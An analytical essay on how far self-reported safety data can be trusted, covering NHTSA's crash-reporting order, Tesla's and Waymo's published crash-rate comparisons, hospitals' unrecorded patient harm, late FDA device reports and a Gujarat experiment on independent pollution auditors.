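Even a car owner who contacts the manufacturer after a crash may not mention that driver assistance was on. If she says only that the airbag deployed, the manufacturer may have no reason to file a report. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that manufacturers with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than those that rely on customers to tell them. The order does not require companies to install better equipment.

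Robotaxis carry multiple sensors and cameras, and NHTSA expects their operators to monitor all crashes routinely. Counts of automated-driving crashes are therefore likely to be more complete than counts for driver assistance, and the two shouldn't be compared as if they were equally reliable.

A report may also lack detail. A company that learns something new must update certain parts of its report, but it has no duty to investigate further. A car's data may show that an airbag deployed without showing whether anyone was hurt. NHTSA expects companies to update only 9% of their five-day reports on driver assistance and 4% of those on automated driving, so for most crashes the public record will consist of what the company knew in the first few days.

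Some companies have also reported the wrong type of system, classifying driver assistance as automated driving or the reverse. NHTSA is working with them to correct this. If a company enters the type of system as "Unknown, see Narrative", NHTSA leaves the report out of its charts, and the company may have had the narrative redacted.

Redaction would also make an omission like Cruise's harder for outsiders to notice, because the false account was in the narrative, though NHTSA can still read the full text. The public files give only the month of each crash and remove the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number, so researchers will struggle to match them with police records. Most people outside the agency therefore cannot reliably compare the two lists to estimate how many crashes are missing.

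NHTSA independently checks that companies are reporting what they should by comparing their reports with police records, press coverage and consumer complaints. This check would be much more informative if the agency published how many unreported crashes it finds, but its May 2026 notice gives no figure.

### Early warning, burden and verification

Several commenters on the renewal wanted more data, including the mileage of each company's fleet. NHTSA replied that the order was an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. The agency can request mileage during an investigation if a crash looks suspicious.

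A single unusual crash can reveal a safety problem without mileage data. NHTSA didn't need to know how many miles Cruise's fleet had driven to see that a car should not pull over with a person underneath it. Mileage matters more for common events such as rear-end collisions, where the warning sign is an unusually high rate. A robotaxi company could easily report its total mileage each month. Mileage is harder to collect for driver-assistance systems, because some manufacturers may not know how far their customers drive with the system on.

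NHTSA also rejected calls for independent verification. It argued that checking reports before they were filed would delay them, and they are meant to reach investigators while the evidence is fresh. This is a reasonable objection to checks before filing, but not to checks afterwards. NHTSA could accept unverified reports within five days, then audit a random sample against the company's sensor data months later. Companies would have a reason to describe every crash accurately because they wouldn't know which ones would be audited.

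The car makers' association, Auto Innovators, asked for five business days to file instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused, noting that companies could add details later. Some commenters disputed its estimates of the paperwork burden. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and costs about $253 in labour. It expects 9,574 submissions a year, including updates, at a total cost of about $2.4 million, an average of $23,000 per company. It says the 2025 changes and companies' greater experience reduced the total annual time from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

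These figures are averages, so a company with many crashes will pay much more, and they cover only the preparation of reports. Serious cases also take longer than two hours. Even so, the estimate would have to be many times too low for the cost to be significant to an industry of car makers and well-funded robotaxi companies.

The complaint about duplicate state reports is better founded. NHTSA accepts that some states ask for the same information in different formats, and it wants comprehensive federal rules to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state laws. A shared form would remove much of the duplicated work. But replacing the state regulators' role would remove a check that can act sooner than NHTSA. In the Cruise case, the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended the permit within 22 days of the crash, while NHTSA's penalty took almost a year.

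### What the order added to voluntary disclosure

Before the order, NHTSA's sources of prompt crash reports were limited and varied by manufacturer. It now expects companies to report about 3,700 driver-assistance crashes and 5,400 automated-driving crashes each year on a standard form. The agency says the driver-assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's oversight.

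The federal reports gave researchers descriptions of individual crashes, including those reported by companies that might never have published a safety report. Researchers can see the kind of road, what the vehicle hit and, unless the company had it redacted, an account of what happened. Some commenters asked NHTSA to make the database easier to use for research, and the agency said it would consider how to present the data.

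Cruise's behaviour in October 2023 allows an unusually direct comparison of mandatory and voluntary disclosure, because the company described the same crash to regulators and reporters in the same week. It had no legal duty to brief reporters, and its leaders believed they owed the media less than regulators. Cruise gave reporters a video that ended too early and never told them about the dragging. It also sent NHTSA a misleading report, but NHTSA got the full video on the first day and a corrected report the following month, and it had the power to punish the omission.

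The order still doesn't give the public a crash rate, so readers who want one have to use figures that companies such as Waymo and Tesla choose to publish.

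## Published crash rates for robotaxis and driver assistance

Waymo and Tesla both publish crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers, but Waymo's comparison is far better. Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance that requires an attentive driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, or between five and six times fewer. Tesla advertises a similar figure, "7x fewer major and minor collisions", on its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

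Comparing a company's crash rate with that of human drivers requires the number of crashes and miles driven for each. Even if all four numbers are accurate, the comparison can mislead if the two crash counts cover different kinds of events.

| | Assisted fleet | Human-driven fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that set off an airbag | 40 | 30 |
| Crashes after which a vehicle needed towing | 120 | 90 |

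The assisted fleet crashes a third more often than the other fleet, whether we count airbag crashes or tow-away crashes. But if its maker compares its 40 airbag crashes with the other fleet's 90 tow-away crashes, the assisted fleet appears to crash 56% less often, even though the maker has included every crash and counted the miles correctly.

### How Tesla reached seven times

Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. For human drivers, it uses an NHTSA database that samples police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla says on its methodology page that the alternatives were worse because one federal database consists mostly of minor crashes, with 71.7% involving only property damage, and another covers only fatal crashes.

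But cars often need towing after crashes too mild to set off an airbag. The tow-away database also records which crashes deployed airbags, which let Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redo the comparison for Reuters (2026) using airbag crashes on both sides. At the time, Tesla's leaders had been claiming that its cars went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Benedetti's figure was about three times, and two other researchers agreed with his calculations.

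The tenfold claim also included Autopilot, a simpler system meant for highways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures in November 2025, which lowered the claim to sevenfold, but it still compared crashes that deployed airbags with crashes that required a tow truck.

Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times as safe as a human driver, because the comparison has other faults. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old. Nearly all car makers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in recent years, so a new car of almost any make should crash less often than the national average, even without FSD.

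Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. Tesla says that five seconds give drivers time to recognise a hazard and take control. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, replies in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that surprised drivers can need much longer. The shorter window can only reduce FSD's count, though perhaps not by much, since a driver who turned FSD off 25 seconds before a crash has usually had time to correct its mistakes. Tesla could show how much the difference matters by publishing the counts for both windows.

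Tesla's figures may also miss severe crashes, because they depend on the car sending data after a collision, and a violent enough crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the same problem in a letter to NHTSA, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) released in June. Missing crashes matter most when Tesla's figures are compared with the national average, because the police would normally record a fatal crash whether or not the car sent data.

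The claim about minor collisions has even weaker support. Tesla estimated the national rate for them, rather than measuring it, by multiplying its national estimate for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. If the tow-away mismatch makes the major rate three times too high, the minor rate is also three times too high.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. On its methodology page, it acknowledges that some of its assumptions may push the US average up or down, but calls the benefit of FSD "clear and undeniable". It argues that the most direct evidence comes from comparing Teslas with FSD on to Teslas without it, and that the national average is supporting evidence.

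### Teslas compared with Teslas

That comparison is much better, because the cars are similar and the same equipment records their crashes. Tesla has published it in detail to support its application for European approval. Its *Article 39* dashboard, named after the EU rule on exemptions for new technology, covers North American driving from January to October 2025. The table shows major collisions per million miles. The manually driven cars all had active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

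| Type of road | With FSD | Driven manually | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34–54%) |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55–78%) |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41–57%) |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21–55%) |

FSD has the lower rate on every type of road, but the differences are much less than sevenfold. Across all roads, the FSD rate is 61% lower. That figure exaggerates the difference because 63% of FSD's miles were on highways, the safest roads in the table, compared with 46% of manual miles. If manually driven Teslas had covered the same distance on FSD's mix of roads, they would have had about 752 major collisions at their recorded rates, compared with FSD's 382. After this adjustment, Tesla's own data suggest that major collisions are 49% less frequent with FSD on.

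Even that may be too favourable. Tesla says it can't adjust these figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. If people turn FSD off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the riskiest miles count as manual driving. Koopman cites reports that FSD itself turns off in sun glare. There could also be an opposite bias if some owners rely on FSD when they are too tired or drunk to drive well. Tesla describes the results as associations rather than proof that FSD caused the difference.

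The rates also describe FSD with an attentive human supervising it, so they can't show how often the car would crash if the human stopped watching, which is what a robotaxi passenger needs to know.

Tesla says it spent several months validating the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. They checked for duplicate crashes and for crashes that Tesla had assigned to the wrong driving mode, and confirmed events against the cars' own data. These checks mainly tested how crashes were classified, so they were unlikely to find crashes where the car sent no data. Tesla has since released figures for five EU countries from 10 April to 26 July 2026, again comparing them with manually driven Teslas. Zecar, a car website, advised caution until regulators or other outsiders could confirm the figures.

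No US regulator appears to have taken responsibility for checking the advertised claim. NHTSA referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and has brought no enforcement action against Tesla. In a letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's statistics and urged it to require companies to disclose their mileage, fleet size and the data behind any public safety claim. CNA's *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data* reports that neither Tesla nor NHTSA responded to requests for comment on the letter.

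### Waymo's comparison with local drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its Safety Impact Hub, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. Outsiders can download the data, which include each crash's report number, and look up the crashes in NHTSA's public files. Waymo (2025) publishes a log of changes to its data and methods, with links to earlier versions, so readers can see whether a better result came from fewer crashes or from one of those changes.

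The human benchmark comes from state police records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary greatly by location. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would look 90% lower than the San Francisco figure but only 66% lower than the Phoenix one.

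Waymo uses the same outcome for both groups and counts crashes regardless of fault. Its published percentages and differences imply the following counts.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

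These intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark. The serious-injury figure is the most fragile. Waymo counts a crash in this category only after it obtains a police report confirming the severity, and marks it as unknown until then. Three more confirmed crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, even those it has to report to NHTSA, because police data don't count a vehicle that avoided contact. This makes Waymo's count consistent with the police data, but it also leaves out any crash its car causes without contact.

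### Which parts are independent

Waymo's crash rate is based on crash reports it is required to file and its own mileage figure, which it publishes voluntarily. The benchmark uses police records and state mileage estimates, which don't come from Waymo.

Waymo's staff also did much of the analysis. John Scanlon, a safety researcher at the company, led the paper on human benchmarks. *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal, published that paper and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, only about a fifth of the miles now on the hub. Peer reviewers can challenge a method, but they don't normally count the crashes again.

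The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, did its own study by reading the crash narratives in the federal files and picking out crashes serious enough for a police report. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, though the sample there was small.

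The IIHS analysis is good evidence that Waymo's advantage doesn't depend on Waymo's analysts. It is less useful as a check on the raw data, because IIHS relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), IIHS researchers also warned that reading crash narratives by hand would become unsustainable as fleets grew.

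Waymo's study with the insurer Swiss Re uses liability claims, which are demands for payment from people who say a driver injured them or damaged their property. This helps make the data more complete, because claimants have a financial reason to come forward and don't work for Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, the study found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Vehicle age therefore explains little of Waymo's result, although it is a serious problem for Tesla's.

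The study's data on human drivers came from Swiss Re's claims records, but Waymo collaborated on the study, which also used Waymo's mileage data. In the March 2026 version of its hub, Waymo described the study as still under peer review. Claims also depend partly on who is at fault, so they can miss crashes in which Waymo's car contributed but the other driver was clearly at fault.

### Human crashes that the police never record

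NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are not reported to the police. A robotaxi's sensors detect most minor collisions, and its operator must report an alleged injury whether or not the police attend. Comparing Waymo's reports directly with police records would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo adjusts its benchmark for injury crashes to account for those the police don't record. If the police record 68% of injury crashes, dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives the full rate, which is 47% higher. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark would be 74% instead of 82%.

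The 32% estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may vary by city. If drivers in San Francisco report more of their injury crashes than the estimate assumes, the corrected benchmark is too high and favours Waymo, and the reverse is true if they report fewer. Waymo also relies on the data in its initial reports, so it may miss an injury that someone mentions a week later.

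Waymo doesn't correct the human rates of airbag crashes and serious injuries for underreporting, and it knows of no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. Any unreported crashes would make the human rate too low, so these comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage. Tesla doesn't correct its national average either, which works against Tesla and offsets some of the errors in its favour.

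None of this could plausibly reverse Waymo's result for injuries. The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than the average driver.

### Deaths, freeways and average drivers

Waymo has not driven far enough to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so at the national rate 271 million miles would produce three or four. A fleet with two deaths over that distance could have a true rate anywhere from more than 90% below the national one to about twice as high. Waymo says its mileage doesn't have to approach the national total, because statistical certainty depends on the number of crashes and the size of the difference. That argument works for injuries and airbag deployments, where the benchmark predicts hundreds of crashes, but not for deaths.

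The results also apply only to the roads where Waymo drove. IIHS noted that its study period included no freeway driving, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Analysts are also concerned that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways too, so the comparison is fair for the roads it covers, but it provides little evidence about safety on freeways or in snow.

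Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the state mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do, the adjustment would improve Waymo's result.

Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that this can lower the injury rate artificially. Empty trips probably don't explain much of the difference, because airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82%, and crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%.

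The choice of benchmark is more open to argument. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. A passenger choosing between Waymo and Uber would want a comparison with ride-hailing drivers, and a regulator might reasonably expect a robotaxi to match a sober, attentive person.

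Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison because it is measuring how its cars affect current road safety. It also says that there is no public, verifiable data on ride-hailing drivers' crashes and mileage. Uber and Lyft report collisions and mileage to California's utilities commission, but the commission has not released the recent reports. Releasing them would let researchers try to compare Waymo's cars with ride-hailing drivers.

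Who was at fault in Waymo's crashes gives some indirect evidence of how Waymo compares with a careful human driver. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from a period ending in 2025. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off. A careful human driver might still have avoided some of the others, so the review doesn't settle whether Waymo is safer than such a driver.

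### Why disengagements are a poor substitute

Before robotaxis had driven enough miles to give useful crash rates, people often compared companies by test miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurred when a human test driver took over or the automated system gave up control. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report disengagements every year.

The ranking was unreliable because companies had to judge which takeovers met the state's definition, and they tested on different roads. A company could improve its figure by driving up and down an easy highway. Counting takeovers also makes cautious companies look worse. If one company tells its test drivers to intervene at the first doubt and another tells them to wait, the first will report more takeovers and may well have fewer crashes. The measure also can't be used for cars with no driver on board, since nobody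 is there to take over.

Tesla still presents falling disengagement rates on its European dashboard as a sign that FSD is becoming more reliable, but rates could also fall because drivers have become less attentive. Tesla also displayed the miles between driver interventions on two large screens in a Utah office. A former employee told Reuters that the figure went "up and down like the stock market" with no consistent improvement.

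In 2025 California's DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of more specific events, such as system failures and cars that stop and block the road. A separate state law, which took effect in July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must report the notice to the DMV. These notices cover only violations that officers see, but they give the DMV a record based on police observations rather than the company's own.

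## Independent checks in hospitals and factories

Researchers have measured how much self-reports leave out in hospitals and factories, where outsiders can check conditions later. Medical records remain after a patient's hospital stay, and a factory that polluted last week will probably still be polluting next week, whereas outsiders can seldom re-examine a car crash once the street is clear. In US hospitals, government reviewers found that the hospitals' own systems had missed about half of the harm to patients. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories wrongly reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. An experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors removed most of those false readings.

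### Harm that hospitals did not record

The hospital figures come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog. It took a nationally representative sample of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Reviewers read their medical records and found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG (2022) estimated that one in four hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm that month. Its physicians judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the events.

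HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether they had captured the 299 events, and they answered for 266. Its July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, counts an event as captured if it appeared in the hospital's incident reporting system or any other system it used to monitor safety. The hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and HHS OIG could not classify the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals therefore captured between 35% and 51% of these events.

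TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons that staff gave for the missed events.

| Reason | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| They could not distinguish it from the patient's illness | 20% |
| Capturing such events was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it but did not | 8% |
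| It happened after the patient had gone home | 4% |

Only the 8% were clear failures by the hospitals' own standards. Most of the rest occurred because staff defined harm differently from reviewers or did not recognize it. For example, a nurse may treat bleeding in a patient on blood thinners as a known side effect and see no need to report it, while an outside reviewer counts it as harm.

The nurse has a reasonable case, because a known side effect may be nobody's mistake. HHS OIG's physicians thought that fewer than half of the events were preventable. Filing a report on every expected complication may also make the reports a hospital could learn from harder to find. But if a hospital doesn't count a complication, it can't tell whether its patients suffer it more often than patients elsewhere. Hospitals' definitions also varied widely, so a low total may reflect a narrow definition rather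 than safe care.

Disagreement over definitions is a weaker excuse for not reporting when the harm is obvious. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital.

In workplace injury records, more serious cases tend to be more likely to make it through each step of reporting. The hospitals, however, were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm, and they were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures. Comparing hospitals only on severe events would therefore not solve the problem of unrecorded harm.

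HHS OIG's list was probably incomplete too, since reviewers can't find harm that nobody wrote down. Hospitals also found 54% of their captured events by reviewing medical records, the same source that HHS OIG used, which makes their systems look more complete than they were. Their systems may instead look less complete than they were if reviewers sometimes blamed treatment for harm caused by the illness. The explanations from staff are less certain than the counts because HHS OIG collected them in 2023, nearly five years after the events.

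Few of the captured events led to any change. HHS OIG had enough information on 48 of them to tell whether the hospital had investigated. Hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

### Duties that hospitals did not meet

Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and hospitals reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires hospitals to report certain infections and can cut their payments by 1% if they don't do so routinely. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also required reports of specified events, often only the most serious.

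Hospitals reported four of the nine infections that CMS required them to report, and one of the eight events that states required them to. Two events came under both rules. States received no report of seven of the eight events under their rules, including two that contributed to a patient's death and two that caused permanent harm. One patient died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital's staff could not confirm whether they had reported the event.

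Confusion probably explains some of this. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's physicians determined that it had developed more than three days after admission. HHS OIG also counted "don't know" as not reported, so hospitals may have reported more than five. With only 15 events, chance alone means the true national share could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 60%.

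Even perfect compliance with these duties would have covered only events that hospitals had captured. HHS OIG's previous study of state reporting, from 2012, also counted events that hospitals had missed. State rules required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 harm events in that sample, and hospitals had reported three.

Hospitals seem to have become better at capturing harm events since 2012. HHS OIG's 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that incident reporting systems captured 14% of these events, compared with at least 35% in the newer study. But the newer figure also includes other monitoring systems, so part of the increase may come from the broader count.

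HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions and a shared taxonomy of patient harm. It also recommended that the inspectors who survey hospitals for CMS prioritize an existing rule requiring hospitals to track and reduce harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the second recommendation, and HHS OIG closed it as unimplemented in November 2025.

### A deadline for device makers

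Medical device manufacturers must report safety events, including malfunctions that could injure someone, to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. The FDA collects the reports in its MAUDE database and uses them to decide on warnings and recalls, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025).

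Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured how often companies met the deadline. For more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, they counted the days between the manufacturer learning of an event and the FDA receiving the report. According to Physician's Weekly, the reports came from 3,028 manufacturers and included 13,587 reports of deaths, about 1.55 million of injuries and 2.87 million of malfunctions.

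| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 15.4% |

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, 13.6% of reports were late, and two-thirds of those were more than five months past the deadline. An even larger share had no usable date, so companies met the deadline in between 71% of cases, if all the undated reports were late, and 86%, if none were.

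This is a weaker check than HHS OIG's. The FDA's date of receipt is independent, but the other date comes from the manufacturer, so a company that enters a later date will appear to have reported on time. The study is good evidence about late reporting, but it can't detect events that companies never reported or estimate how many there were.

A small number of manufacturers submitted most of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). These companies may be unusually slow, or they may just file many reports. A company that files a million reports, 5% of them late, adds 50,000 late reports to the database, while a hundred companies that file 100 each, all late, add only 10,000. The FDA would need each company's rate of late reporting to know which ones have a problem. Either way, it could substantially reduce the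 total number of late reports by dealing with a few companies.

The FDA received an average of about 3,600 of these reports a day, so its staff could investigate only a small share in depth. The deadline still gave companies willing to comply a common standard, and most reports with valid dates met it. It also let university researchers count the late reports, which nobody could do for Uber's voluntary reports. But a deadline gives little protection against a company that backdates or withholds reports, because it doesn't by itself make discovery more likely.

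The missing dates should be easy to fix, because a computer can reject a report with a blank or impossible date. If the FDA penalised late reports but kept accepting undated ones, slow companies would have a reason to leave the date out.

An editorial that accompanied the study called for a more basic change, a move to active surveillance, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025). MAUDE is a passive system, in which the FDA waits for reports. In active surveillance, someone searches data from routine medical care for signs that a device is failing. Like HHS OIG's record review, this could find harm that the manufacturer had never heard about.

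### Auditors who worked for the factories

Since 1996, long before the experiment, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An outside auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends the results to the plant and the board. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

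As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the board decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But the prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000.

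The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely looked at them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow them up.

With the board's help, Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

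- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

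Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The auditors had reported that 73% of the plants emitted particulate matter (soot and dust) at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and that 7% exceeded it. The colleges found that 59% exceeded it.

The pattern was similar, though less extreme, across all the pollutants together. These figures are approximate.

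| Readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Two honest readings can differ because emissions vary from week to week, but such differences would go in both directions and largely cancel out. They would not produce a cluster of readings just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit.

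Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant was not paying it. The improvement was therefore not due to more honest firms joining the new system.

### Less pollution, from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be very small. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change.

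The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour only where they expected the board to act on accurate readings.

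The new system made auditors more truthful, but it did not solve the problem of missing reports. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants under it did not submit an audit report, much the same as before. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old arrangement, the plants that did not submit included especially dirty ones.

### Which changes mattered

The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-measurement, because all three began together at every plant under the new system. Bonuses for accuracy started a year later, which gives some indication of their effect. The pollution that auditors reported had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. The jump is consistent with bonuses making auditors more truthful, but no group of plants continued with the other three changes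 alone, so something else could have caused it.

There is also tentative evidence that the re-measurements improved accuracy. Among plants that hired their own auditors, audit firms became more accurate after the colleges had visited one of their clients, perhaps because the firms realised that someone might check their work.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and invent the readings as before. If the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. An auditor assigned by the regulator can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests. The old rules limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, but that did little good when the plant could choose the next one.

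Credit ratings provide further evidence about the effect of who pays the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

The new system looks affordable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant, including cleanup spending by the plants, and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also caution that the trial lasted only two years. Over a longer one, the people who re-measure might begin to collude with the auditors.

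### From smokestacks to incidents

A smokestack is unusually easy to check because its location is known, the law specifies what to measure, and a second team can return ten days later with the same equipment. Harm to a patient happens once, and somebody has to recognise it before anyone can report it. Gujarat's auditors mostly had a reason to hide high readings or avoid taking them, but two-thirds of the events that hospitals missed were events that staff did not see as harm or could not distinguish from illness. An auditor with better incentives would still miss those events if they read only the hospital's incident reports. RALIANCE's audit of how Uber's and Lyft's complaints were classified had the same limit.

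The closest equivalent to re-measuring a smokestack is to have a second reviewer check the original records, as HHS OIG did. Whoever runs the check can also adopt Gujarat's other reforms by assigning the reviewers, paying them from a common fund and having someone else reread a random sample. Pay for accuracy would be harder to copy because doctors may honestly disagree about whether a complication counts as harm, whereas two chemists testing the same sample should get nearly the same number. Without the common definitions that HHS OIG wants, a bonus for matching the second reviewer could reward doctors for guessing that reviewer's opinion.

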